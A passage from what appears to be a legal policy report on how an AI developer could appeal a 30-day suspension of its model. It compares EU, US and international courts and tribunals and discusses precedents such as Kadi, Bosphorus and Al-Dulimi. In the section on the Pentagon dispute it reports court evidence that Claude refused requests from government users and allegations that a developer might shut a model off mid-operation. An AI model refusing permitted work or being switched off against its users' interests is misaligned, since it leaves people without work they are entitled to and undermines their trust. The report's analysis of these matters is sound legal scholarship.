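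The logs matter most when the hearing comes after the order. They can show whether anyone used the bypass before the company closed it, and Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days partly to investigate such misuse. The law in *Mallen* allowed the agency 90 days to reach a decision. If another developer deleted its logs after 30 days, the most useful evidence could be gone before an agency with that much time decided. None of the stopping laws in Perez's survey fully specifies what a company must preserve. A suspension order should therefore require the developer to keep its logs and an exact copy of the model, and require the agency to keep a complete record of its own tests.

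## Where a company can appeal and how long it takes

A hearing before the agency leaves the decision with the people who made it, so a company under a suspension order also needs an independent judge. To help the developer in the 30-day example, the judge would have to rule before the order lapses. Most existing courts would take months or years longer than that.

### Boards, international courts and national judges

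Several EU agencies have an internal appeal board, which is the forum closest to the evidence. Its members are independent of the officials who took the decision and often know the technical field. An appeal to the European Chemicals Agency's board suspends the agency's decision until the board rules. This works for demands for more laboratory tests, which the board often reviews, but the same rule would let an AI developer suspend an emergency order simply by appealing. At the Single Resolution Board, the EU's agency for failing banks, a decision stays in force during an appeal unless the appeal panel suspends it. The panel must rule within a month, but it does not hear challenges to a bank rescue itself. A company must normally go to such a board before it goes to court, so a slow board also delays the court case. The European Commission has no appeal board for its AI orders, so a developer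 would go straight to court.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears only disputes between states, so a company must persuade its government to take up the case. In April 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned a factory for six months. It belonged to ELSI, an Italian subsidiary of the US company Raytheon. ELSI appealed to the prefect, the senior state official in the province, who annulled the requisition in August 1969. By then the six months were long over and ELSI was bankrupt. The United States later took the case to the ICJ, which rejected the claim in 1989. The court can act faster when a government asks for an interim order. In 1951 it took 13 days to issue one protecting the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, whose business Iran had nationalised. Iran ignored the order, and a year later the court decided that it had no jurisdiction.

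Companies can apply directly to the European Court of Human Rights, but only after trying the domestic courts. According to ECHR Blog (2026), the court now takes an average of 28 months, down from 68, over "impact" cases, which it considers to have wider importance, and it hopes to reach 18. It can find that a state violated the company's rights and award money, but it cannot annul the order. It also cannot hear complaints against an international agency that has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

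National courts are usually quicker, because they have duty judges and established procedures for emergencies. Even so, when Meta asked the Oslo court to suspend Norway's 2023 ban on its advertising, the court's refusal came on 6 September, 33 days after the ban took effect. Since 1987, however, only the EU's own courts have been able to declare an EU act invalid. A national judge who seriously doubts that an EU order is valid can suspend the national measure that carries it out, but must then refer the question to the Court of Justice.

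### An action against the Commission

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a decision addressed to it. The company has two months from notification to file, plus ten days that the court's rules allow for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. A developer under a Commission emergency order could argue in such a case that the 2026 regulation behind the order goes beyond what the AI Act allows.

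Companies can challenge only acts with binding legal effects, and the Commission might argue that an Article 93 request to withdraw a model does not bind anyone. But the court looks at an act's substance instead of its title. Since a developer that ignores an Article 93 request risks a large fine, a judge would probably treat the request as binding.

Customers would find it harder to sue than the developer would. A person who did not receive the decision must normally show that it affects them directly and individually, a test the Court of Justice set in 1963 when it rejected a clementine importer's challenge. A hospital or software firm that lost access along with thousands of others would almost certainly fail this test. A member state can sue without showing any interest of its own. If the Commission suspended a French developer's model, France could challenge the order in court even though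 it has no veto.

Suing does not stop the order. Article 278 leaves an EU decision in force while the case continues, unless the court suspends it, and Article 279 allows other interim measures. A judge could, for example, let the developer keep serving hospitals while the rest of the suspension stood. The president of the General Court normally decides these requests and applies three conditions, all of which the company must meet:

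- its case must look serious on a first examination;
- it must be likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment;
- its interest in relief must outweigh the interest in keeping the order.

Harm is usually the hardest to show, because EU judges treat lost money as repairable when the company could later claim damages. They make exceptions if the company might not survive or would permanently lose an important share of its market. They also count the resources of the whole corporate group. A large developer would therefore struggle to show irreparable harm from a month without one model, whereas a start-up with a single product might succeed.

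Companies rarely seem to meet these conditions. *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) records 39 applications for interim measures that the General Court finished handling in 2025. The court granted one, dismissed 28 and closed the other ten without a ruling. The successful application concerned public procurement, where since 2015 a losing bidder with a strong case has needed to show only serious harm, not irreparable harm. The one application about digital regulation failed. The numbers are small and some of the applications were probably weak, but a developer's lawyers could not promise a good chance of winning interim measures.

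The president can also suspend an order before the Commission has replied, and can change or cancel that suspension at any time. The Court of Justice has a similar power. In July 2017 the Commission asked it to halt logging in Poland's Białowieża Forest, and the court's vice-president ordered the halt seven days later without waiting for Poland's answer. In an AI case, the Commission would have issued its order without hearing the developer, and the president would be suspending it without hearing the Commission. A judge would hesitate to do that if the Commission had cited a danger to the public. The developer would have a better chance if it asked for something small, such as permission to keep serving existing customers for three days.

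Requests take longer when both sides present arguments. In July 2023 Amazon asked the General Court to suspend its duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. The court's president granted the request about twelve weeks later, in late September. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision the following March.

A final judgment takes longer still. The cases that the General Court completed in 2025 took an average of 18.9 months, or 16.0 months if 404 nearly identical pension cases count as one. Competition cases that ended in a judgment averaged 32.5 months, and they are probably a closer guide to a contested AI order because they also involve large companies and complicated evidence. A developer can request an expedited procedure, but the court granted three such requests in 2025 and refused 11. The losing side can then appeal on points of law to the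 Court of Justice, where cases of all kinds took an average of 16.7 months, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026).

### WhatsApp and the wrong defendant

A company can lose years by suing the wrong body, which is an easy mistake to make when an order passes through a national regulator. In December 2018 Ireland's data protection regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, told people clearly enough how it used their data. Other national regulators objected to Ireland's draft decision, so the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board. The board found further infringements and told the Irish regulator to reconsider its fines, in a decision that PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* dates to 28 July 2021. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225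 million.

WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the board's decision, but in December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It considered the decision an intermediate step, so the company could challenge only Ireland's final decision, in an Irish court. But that court could not have annulled the board's findings without a ruling from the Court of Justice.

On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that WhatsApp could sue the board after all. By then WhatsApp had spent four and a half years establishing which court should hear its complaint. The court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) gives two main reasons. The board had stated its final position on every issue referred to it, so its decision was not an intermediate step. It had also directly changed WhatsApp's legal position, because the Irish regulator could not alter the result. The court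 sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether the board was right.

The judgment helps companies when the regulator has no choice about the result, but some orders leave part of the decision to the regulator. In the Meta case of 2023, the board required a ban and the Irish regulator chose its wording. A company that disliked both would have to challenge the ban in Luxembourg and the wording in Dublin, and could not safely wait for one case to end before starting the other. Since 1994 the Court of Justice has held that someone who could clearly have challenged an EU act directly, but missed the deadline, cannot later challenge it through a national court. The 2026 ruling makes it clearer when a company can sue directly, so a company that misses the deadline is more likely to be barred under this rule.

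A treaty could avoid this confusion for the 30-day order by naming one court to hear the whole dispute, including challenges to any national measure that carries out the order. The agency could print the court's name and the deadline on the order, so the company would know on the first day where to appeal. National governments might object that their own courts could no longer review these measures.

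### Two suits for one dispute

Anthropic had to sue twice over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, because the Pentagon had used two laws. Anthropic could challenge the designation under an older procurement law in an ordinary federal court, and it chose the one in northern California. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review decisions under that law, and companies have 60 days to file. The court records and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give these dates:

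| Date in 2026 | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues and asks for an emergency injunction | Anthropic files its petition |
| 11 March | | Anthropic asks for a stay, a pause in the designation during the case |
| 26 March | Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 2 April | The government appeals | |
| 8 April | | The court refuses the stay but speeds up the case |
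| 19 May | | The judges hear oral argument |
| 27 August | Lin gives final judgment, mostly for Anthropic | |
| 25 September | | The court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Anthropic sued five days after receiving notice of the designation, before it had seen the full case against it. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials only on 19 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Filing before the evidence arrives saves days of court time, but the company may have to guess what it is disputing.

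Lin issued the injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold, so the injunction gave Anthropic effective relief from the designation it covered. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, however, and by 8 April the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company and begun removing Claude from its systems.

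The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse Anthropic a stay in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an unsigned order. American judges weigh four factors: whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would harm the other side, and the public interest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover its financial losses even if it won. The EU courts in Luxembourg would have counted the prospect of compensation against it. The American judges still refused the stay, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with court control over the military's AI supply during a conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

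An AI agency would make the same comparison, describing the possible harm as an attack on hospitals or power stations and the developer's loss as a month's revenue. The developer would do better to show that the stop would harm others, such as customers who use its model to defend their own networks. It could also show that the stop would achieve little, for example because rival models give users the same help.

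#### A later hearing as a cure

In September the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's due process claim. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, holds that the Pentagon promptly gave its reasons and then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them. Anthropic had argued that the matter was not urgent enough to justify skipping advance notice. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that any mistake was harmless because the Pentagon later considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision.

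That reasoning would let an agency skip the prior hearing, hold one afterwards, reject everything the company said and then cite the rejection as proof that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. But officials are harder to persuade once they have announced a decision. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion four weeks earlier about the other designation. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the older law's narrower definition of risk, so the two designations could lawfully have different outcomes. The two courts' views on urgency and prior notice are harder to reconcile.

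Anthropic's case is still unresolved. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. When he wrote on 20 November, more than eight months after Anthropic sued, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

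Winning a case may not remove the order either. The D.C. Circuit's August ruling for Hesai left the company's label in place because the Pentagon's errors were only procedural. The government sought the same result in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court refused because the designation there had failed on substance as well as procedure, and the government had not shown that cancelling it would cause harm. A developer that proved only that the AI agency had skipped a hearing might win its case and still be unable to sell its model. The treaty could require judges to lift a suspension after a serious procedural error unless the agency proved a continuing danger.

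### Tribunals designed for speed

States have set up much faster procedures for detained ships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires governments to release foreign vessels held for certain offences, such as illegal fishing, if the owner provides a reasonable bond. If a government does not release the ship, and the two states do not agree on another court within ten days of the detention, the ship's flag state can apply to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal must open its hearing within about 15 days of the application and give judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends.

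The tribunal's first case concerned the *Saiga*, a tanker that supplied fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea had detained the ship, and its flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, applied for its release on 13 November 1997. The tribunal ordered the release 21 days later in return for a bond that included $400,000. Guinea did not let the ship leave until the end of February, nearly three months after the judgment.

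The tribunal could work quickly because it did not decide whether the *Saiga* had broken Guinean law. An AI court could likewise decide only whether a model should return to service during the investigation, and on what conditions. Instead of posting a bond, the developer might have to block questions about attacking networks, serve only customers it had identified and keep every log. One drawback of the shipping rule for companies is that only the flag state, or someone acting on its behalf, can apply. A government could authorise the company's own lawyers to apply in its name, as some flag states have done, and an AI treaty could let governments do this in advance.

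Sports arbitrators are even faster. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, based in Lausanne, has kept arbitrators at every summer Olympics since 1996 and every winter Games since 1998. A panel of three must normally rule within 24 hours of an application. In extremely urgent cases, it can suspend the disputed decision before hearing the other side. It can also announce the result before writing its reasons.

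In February 2022 such a panel considered the temporary suspension of Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater who had tested positive for a banned drug in December. Russia's anti-doping agency had suspended her and lifted the suspension the next day. The International Olympic Committee appealed on 11 February, and other sports bodies soon joined it. On 14 February the panel let her compete, partly because of her age and the laboratory's delay in reporting the result. In January 2024, after a full hearing, the court's arbitrators disqualified her from the date of the test. The first panel had to decide only whether she could skate that week, so its decision was not necessarily wrong.

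Athletes accept this system when they enter the Games, and their case files are usually short. An AI dispute would involve test records, source code and perhaps secret intelligence. A 24-hour panel with a technical adviser could still settle whether the evaluators tested the right version, but a slower court should probably decide how dangerous the model is.

### The 30-day order on a calendar

Suppose the agency's order takes effect on Monday 1 March 2027, so its last day is Tuesday 30 March. The developer's lawyers file on Friday 5 March, a day faster than Anthropic's did. If each forum took as long as it did in the case named, or as its rules allow, the developer would get a ruling on these dates:

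| Forum | Time to a ruling | Date of ruling | Days of suspension left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel like those at the Olympics | 24 hours under its rules | 6 March | 24 |
| EU judge, before hearing the other side | 7 days (Białowieża) | 12 March | 18 |
| US trial court, preliminary injunction | 17 days (Anthropic) | 22 March | 8 |
| Law of the sea tribunal, prompt release | 21 days (*Saiga*) | 26 March | 4 |
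| D.C. Circuit, request for a stay | 30 days from the petition (Anthropic) | 4 April | None |
| Appeal panel of the Single Resolution Board | One month under its rules | 5 April | None |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | 43 days (NORI's case against the seabed authority) | 17 April | None |
| EU judge, after hearing both sides | About 12 weeks (Amazon) | Late May | None |
| D.C. Circuit, final ruling | 200 days (Anthropic) | 21 September | None |
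| General Court, annulment | 16.0 to 18.9 months on average | July to October 2028 | None |

Four of the ten would rule in time, but one of them, the law of the sea tribunal, would be too late if its waiting period applied. The company could then file no earlier than 11 March, and a ruling 21 days later would come on 1 April, two days after the order ended. The US trial court is the only one of the four that has ruled on an order against an AI company. An appeal from the General Court could last into 2030, when the suspended model would probably be several generations old.

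The treaty could set its own deadlines. It might give a duty judge seven days from when the agency hands over its evidence to decide whether the suspension should continue. If the agency delivered the evidence on the day of the order, the developer would have a ruling by 8 March. The American mining law upheld in *Hodel* gives officials five days to rule on temporary relief. Seven days would be demanding for a court with no experience of AI, so the treaty should also specify what happens if the judge is late. Letting the order lapse would put pressure on the court, but a developer could then win by filing more documents than the judge could read in time.

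Court delays matter more when an order lasts longer. Under one of the Commission's open-ended interim orders, a model could stay off the market for 18.9 months, the length of an average case. Even if its developer won, it would have lost far more than a developer whose 30-day order expired before a judge reviewed it.

After the 30 days are over, the agency may argue that the court has nothing left to decide. American courts make an exception for disputes that end before a court can rule and are likely to happen again to the same party. The Supreme Court has treated even two years as short enough to qualify. EU judges may also continue a case if the company still has a real interest in the result, for example because the institution could repeat the mistake. The developer should try to keep its case going, because a ruling would bind the agency next time. If the developer had already replaced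 the model, it would need to show that the agency might treat the new version the same way.

### How closely judges check the danger

Judges who rule in time must still decide how far to trust the agency on a technical question. EU courts give institutions wide discretion over complex scientific judgements and look for a manifest error. But in 2005, in a case about the packaging company Tetra Laval, the Court of Justice explained that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough, and whether it supports the conclusion. The developer in the example could win on accuracy alone if it proved that the agency had tested a version that never went on sale.

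A company would find it much harder to win a dispute over how dangerous the right version is. In December 1998, EU ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, the only producer, sued in January 1999. The president of the court refused to suspend the ban that June, and the court upheld it in September 2002. It held that institutions could act before the science was certain, though not on a purely hypothetical risk. They could also depart from expert advice if they gave scientific reasons of equal quality. An AI agency could therefore treat a model as more or less dangerous than its evaluators did, but it would have to explain why in terms that other evaluators could test.

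EU judges have more power over fines than over suspensions. Under the AI Act, they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a developer of general-purpose models. If the Commission suspends a model, they can annul the order but cannot replace it with a milder one, even though the suspension may cost the company more than a fine.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber has less power to review decisions than an EU court. Under Article 189 of the law of the sea convention, it cannot replace the International Seabed Authority's judgement with its own or strike down the Authority's rules. A mining company can claim that a decision breached its contract or the convention, exceeded the Authority's powers or misused them, and it can seek damages. If an AI court had the same limits and the treaty allowed suspensions for "worrisome" behaviour, as the MIRI draft does, a developer could challenge almost nothing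 except the agency's procedure and motives. If the treaty instead set narrow grounds for suspension, even a deferential judge could check whether they had been met.

The two Anthropic judgments show how much the wording of the law matters. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied a law that allowed the designation only if there was a risk of sabotage. Judge Lin noted that officials wrote their factual justification one business day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 17 March a senior official told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

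The D.C. Circuit applied the broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon because Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Anthropic's good intentions did not help its case because the law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that each new version could behave differently and that the military could not use systems "trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, because the law lists it alongside sabotage.

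Both courts had evidence that Claude had refused requests from government users. The majority counted this in the Pentagon's favour. Lin gave little weight to one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, because the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. A court would have more reason to examine such details if a treaty required the regulator to prove how likely a failure is and what harm would follow.

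A specialist court could examine them more confidently. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and serves 18 EU countries, can add judges trained in science or engineering to its panels. An AI court could do the same, although many qualified people would have worked for the companies that appear before it.

### Immunity from suit

A court must first agree to hear the case. International organisations are usually immune from national courts so that no single country can control them through its judges. If a developer in Munich sued the AI agency in a German court, the court might therefore dismiss the case without considering the evidence against the developer's model, however weak that evidence was.

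The leading European case concerned two British computer programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy. Outside companies had supplied them to the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, where they had worked since the 1970s. When their contracts ended, they asked a German labour court to rule that they had become the agency's employees. German courts accepted the agency's claim to immunity and rejected the suit. The two men complained that this denied them access to a court.

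In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The court held that immunity served a legitimate purpose and considered it important that the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the space agency's independent appeals board or sued the companies that supplied them. The developer in the example has no such company to sue. If the treaty also provided no appeal board or tribunal, the developer could argue that Germany had created an agency with power over companies and left them without access to a judge.

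That argument might fail if the order came from the UN Security Council. In 2013 the same court let the Netherlands uphold the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to sue the UN. It reasoned that national courts should not interfere with the Council's peacekeeping under the UN Charter. An AI agency created by an ordinary treaty would have a weaker claim to immunity, but states could strengthen it by attaching the agency to the Council.

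American law protects international organisations somewhat less. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute gives them the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. Indian farmers and fishermen had sued the corporation over environmental damage they blamed on a power plant it financed. An order to stop a model is an exercise of public authority, so an American judge would probably not treat it as commercial. The agency's founding treaty could also give it wider immunity.

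If a national regulator or the US Secretary of Commerce adopts the order, the developer can sue the regulator or the Secretary at home without overcoming the agency's immunity. When the agency acts directly, the treaty has to provide a tribunal to hear the challenge. It could waive the agency's immunity for challenges to suspension orders but keep it for suits over staff, offices and internal papers. The waiver should name a tribunal that can lift the order within days, since an appeals board that met twice a year might satisfy the letter of *Waite and Kennedy* and still be useless to a company suspended for a month.

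## When courts refuse to apply an international order

If the treaty names no tribunal and immunity protects the agency, the developer can still challenge the order when it enters national or EU law. A national or EU authority has to carry out the order, and a judge can stop that authority without claiming power over the agency. The EU's highest court blocked a United Nations sanction this way in 2008, after the Security Council had frozen a man's assets without telling him why.

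### Yassin Kadi's two victories

In 1999 the Security Council ordered states to freeze the Taliban's money, and in 2000 it extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and his associates. A Sanctions Committee made up of all the Council's members decides whose names go on the list. On 17 October 2001 it added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. Two days later the European Commission copied his name into an EU regulation, which froze his assets in every member state, although nobody had shown him any evidence.

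Kadi could not sue the UN, so in December 2001 he sued the EU institutions. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected his claim in September 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no choice about whom to list, so a judge who reviewed the regulation would in effect be reviewing the Security Council. The court found no breach of *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture, and it was unwilling to review the Council's decisions on any other ground.

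The Court of Justice of the European Communities reversed the lower court's ruling on 3 September 2008 in *Kadi v Council & Commission*. It held that an international agreement cannot override the constitutional principles of the EU's own treaty, which include respect for fundamental rights. The judges said they were reviewing only the EU regulation. If they annulled it, the EU would no longer be carrying out the UN resolution, but the resolution would keep its primacy in international law.

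The judges then found that the EU had plainly ignored Kadi's right to be heard. As in the later People's Mojahedin case, the EU could impose the first freeze without warning but had to give him the grounds promptly, and it had not done so in nearly seven years. It had also given the court no evidence, because the Council argued that judges should not examine such material. The court therefore could not tell whether the freeze was justified, and it annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi.

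He did not get his money back, because the court kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The court noted that the measure might still turn out to be justified. That remedy would be worthless against the 30-day order, since a developer who won on the tenth day could remain suspended until the thirtieth.

In October 2008 the Commission sent Kadi a summary of reasons from the Sanctions Committee. He replied in November, and on 28 November, five days before the deadline, the Commission put him back on the list. The General Court annulled this second listing on 30 September 2010, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Commission v Kadi*. The court also questioned whether a freeze that had lasted nearly ten years could still be called temporary.

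The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) that the EU could not restrict Kadi "without evidence to substantiate his involvement in terrorist activities". The judges had checked whether each reason for listing him was detailed enough for him to answer, and then whether any evidence supported it. One reason that passed both tests could have been enough to uphold the listing.

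Most of the reasons were detailed enough, but none was supported by evidence. One was that an attack on a US facility might have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which Kadi held shares. He denied knowing of any such plan, and the EU had no evidence to rebut his denial. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the Commission had only the UN's summary, so it was not withholding evidence. The court expected an authority in that position to seek more information from the Sanctions Committee and, through it, from the government that had proposed the listing.

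A national regulator that carries out an AI agency's order could, like the Commission, have no evidence to show a judge. If the agency sent it only a one-page summary of the test results, the regulator could not rebut a developer's claim that the evaluators had used the wrong version. To prevent this, the agency would have to send its test records with the order, or promise to hand them over within hours of a challenge.

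| Date | Step | Time since the UN listing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2001 | UN committee lists Kadi | |
| 21 September 2005 | Court of First Instance rejects his claim | 3 years 11 months |
| 3 September 2008 | Court of Justice annuls the EU freeze, with a delay | 6 years 10 months |
| 28 November 2008 | Commission lists him again | 7 years 1 month |
| 30 September 2010 | General Court annuls the second listing | 8 years 11 months |
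| 5 October 2012 | UN committee removes him | 10 years 11 months |
| 18 July 2013 | Court of Justice dismisses the appeals | 11 years 9 months |

The UN lifted its restrictions on Kadi in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013), and the EU followed within days. Kadi's final victory came nine months after the freeze ended.

### Solange

In the 2008 case, both sides proposed rules using the phrase "so long as" (*solange* in German), borrowed from the German Federal Constitutional Court, which had used it to settle its own relationship with European law. Kadi argued that EU courts had to review the freeze so long as the UN itself gave people no adequate protection. The Commission argued that the courts had to stay out so long as the UN offered an acceptable hearing through an administrative procedure.

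The first *Solange* ruling, in 1974, concerned a German trading company that had paid a deposit for a European licence to export maize meal and lost part of it when it did not export the full amount in time. The European Court of Justice had already upheld the deposit system. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided, by five votes to three, that it could still review the system under the German constitution, so long as the European Community had no catalogue of fundamental rights comparable to Germany's. It then found that the system was compatible with the German constitution.

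Over the next twelve years the Court of Justice developed a body of rulings on fundamental rights. In 1986, in a dispute over imported mushrooms, the German court reversed its presumption. Under this original form of the equivalent protection test, it would no longer review European measures so long as the European courts generally protected rights to much the same degree as the German constitution.

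The word "generally" makes the test very hard for a company to meet. In 2000, in a case about EU rules on banana imports, Germany's constitutional court explained that a challenger must show that the overall level of protection has declined, not merely that protection failed in its own case. Even if a German AI developer proved that the Commission had suspended its model unfairly, the constitutional court would reject its fundamental rights complaint, because the developer can go to the EU's General Court, which usually protects those rights.

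Germany also applies the idea to bodies outside the EU. Companies that had lost disputes at the European Patent Office, an international organisation based in Munich, complained that its internal boards of appeal were not proper courts. In November 2022 the constitutional court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible because the companies had not shown that legal protection was still below the constitutional minimum after a 2016 reform made the boards more independent. The decision is encouraging for an AI agency because it suggests that specialist boards can be enough if they are independent of the officials they review. Developers might face a long wait for a ruling, though, since the oldest complaint had been pending since 2010.

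### An aircraft in Dublin

The European Court of Human Rights adopted a version of the German test in 2005, in a case brought by Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish charter company. Bosphorus had leased two aircraft from the Yugoslav national airline for four years from 1992. In May 1993, Ireland impounded one of them while it was in Dublin for maintenance, under an EU regulation that implemented UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. Nobody accused Bosphorus of breaking the sanctions. The Court of Justice nonetheless upheld the seizure in July 1996, and the Irish Supreme Court followed its ruling.

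Bosphorus then complained to the human rights court in Strasbourg. A state cannot escape the European Convention on Human Rights by handing powers to an international organisation, but the judges did not want to obstruct international cooperation by examining every decision such an organisation makes. They therefore presumed that a state complies with the Convention when it merely carries out its duties as a member of an organisation whose protection of rights is at least equivalent to the Convention's. "Equivalent" means comparable, not identical. A complainant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient". The German version has no such exception.

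The court found that the rights recognised by EU law, and the courts available to enforce them, were sufficient. Ireland had no choice but to impound the aircraft, so the presumption applied and Bosphorus lost. The first successful rebuttal against an EU measure came only in 2021, in the case of a man whom France had surrendered to Romania despite evidence of bad prison conditions.

The airline's lease had run out by the time the Court of Justice ruled, but Strasbourg still treated that court's involvement as adequate protection. This is a serious weakness for developers. The presumption depends mainly on whether judges can review the measure, and much less on whether they can do so while a ruling would still make a difference. A suspended developer could argue that review is manifestly deficient if it always comes after the order has lapsed. That argument seems right, but *Bosphorus* gives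 it little support.

### Nada and Al-Dulimi

The European Court of Human Rights can defer to the EU's own courts. The UN sanctions system had no courts, and the human rights court faced that problem in two cases against Switzerland, which is outside the EU and applies UN sanctions itself. In a commentary on the second case, De Koker (2016) calls the conflict between UN Security Council resolutions and the European Convention on Human Rights a recurrent theme in the court's rulings.

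Youssef Nada, an elderly Italian-Egyptian businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. The UN put him on its sanctions list in November 2001. Switzerland later barred him from entering or crossing its territory, so he could not leave the enclave, even to see doctors elsewhere in Italy. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 for lack of evidence, but Switzerland did not tell the Sanctions Committee until 2009. The committee removed him from the list the same month it was told.

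In Nada v. Switzerland (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated Youssef Nada's right to respect for private and family life and his right to an effective remedy by the way it applied a UN travel ban to him. The court avoided deciding whether the UN Charter or the European Convention on Human Rights prevailed. It reasoned that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and had not used that freedom to take account of his age, his health and where he lived. By the same logic, a government might be liable if its national regulator could exempt hospitals from an AI suspension but never considered doing so, even though an international agency had ordered the suspension.

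Switzerland had less freedom in the second case. Security Council Resolution 1483 of 2003 required states to "freeze without delay" the assets of people connected with Saddam Hussein's government, and then to transfer them to a fund for rebuilding Iraq. Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the UN had listed as the former head of finance for the Iraqi secret services, had money in Switzerland, as did Montana Management, a Panamanian company he ran. They challenged the confiscation. The Swiss courts dismissed the case because the Council's resolutions bound the government, according to the American Society of International Law. The Swiss Federal Court had only checked that their names were on the UN list, according to European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016).

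In June 2016 the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber found, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had denied the applicants in the Al-Dulimi case a fair hearing, as the Swiss government reported in *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016). A smaller chamber had reached the same result in 2013 because the UN procedure failed the test of equivalent protection. The Grand Chamber did not use that test. It held that nothing in the UN sanctions resolution expressly barred courts from checking whether a listing was arbitrary, so Switzerland could have obeyed both the UN and the Convention.

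Switzerland should have let Al-Dulimi present evidence to a judge that his listing was arbitrary. The judge should have been able to obtain reasonably precise information about the reasons for the listing, in confidence if necessary. If that information was unavailable, that would itself strongly suggest that the listing was arbitrary.

Some of the judges found this reading of the resolution strained. Judge Kūris agreed that Switzerland had violated the Convention but did not "unreservedly support" the reasoning in *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016). Judge Angelika Nußberger dissented because she thought the Council's wording was too clear to leave room for judicial review. Their doubts are reasonable, since a duty to freeze "without delay" does not obviously allow time for a trial. The Grand Chamber's approach is also limited, because the Council could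 defeat it by adding a sentence to its next resolution, and the drafters of an AI treaty could do the same.

Still, the arbitrariness check may be the most practical of these tests for the 30-day order. A judge who checked only that the developer's model was the one named in the order would repeat the Swiss court's mistake. The check the Strasbourg court wanted would let the developer show that the evaluators had tested something else, and a judge could settle that question quickly.

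### The UN's response

In 2001 a person on the al-Qaida list could ask for removal only through a government. From 2006 people could send requests to a UN office called the focal point, but the Court of Justice of the European Communities noted in 2008 that they still could not take part in the procedure or send a lawyer. The Court also noted that the Sanctions Committee did not have to give reasons or disclose evidence, and that any one of its members could veto a removal.

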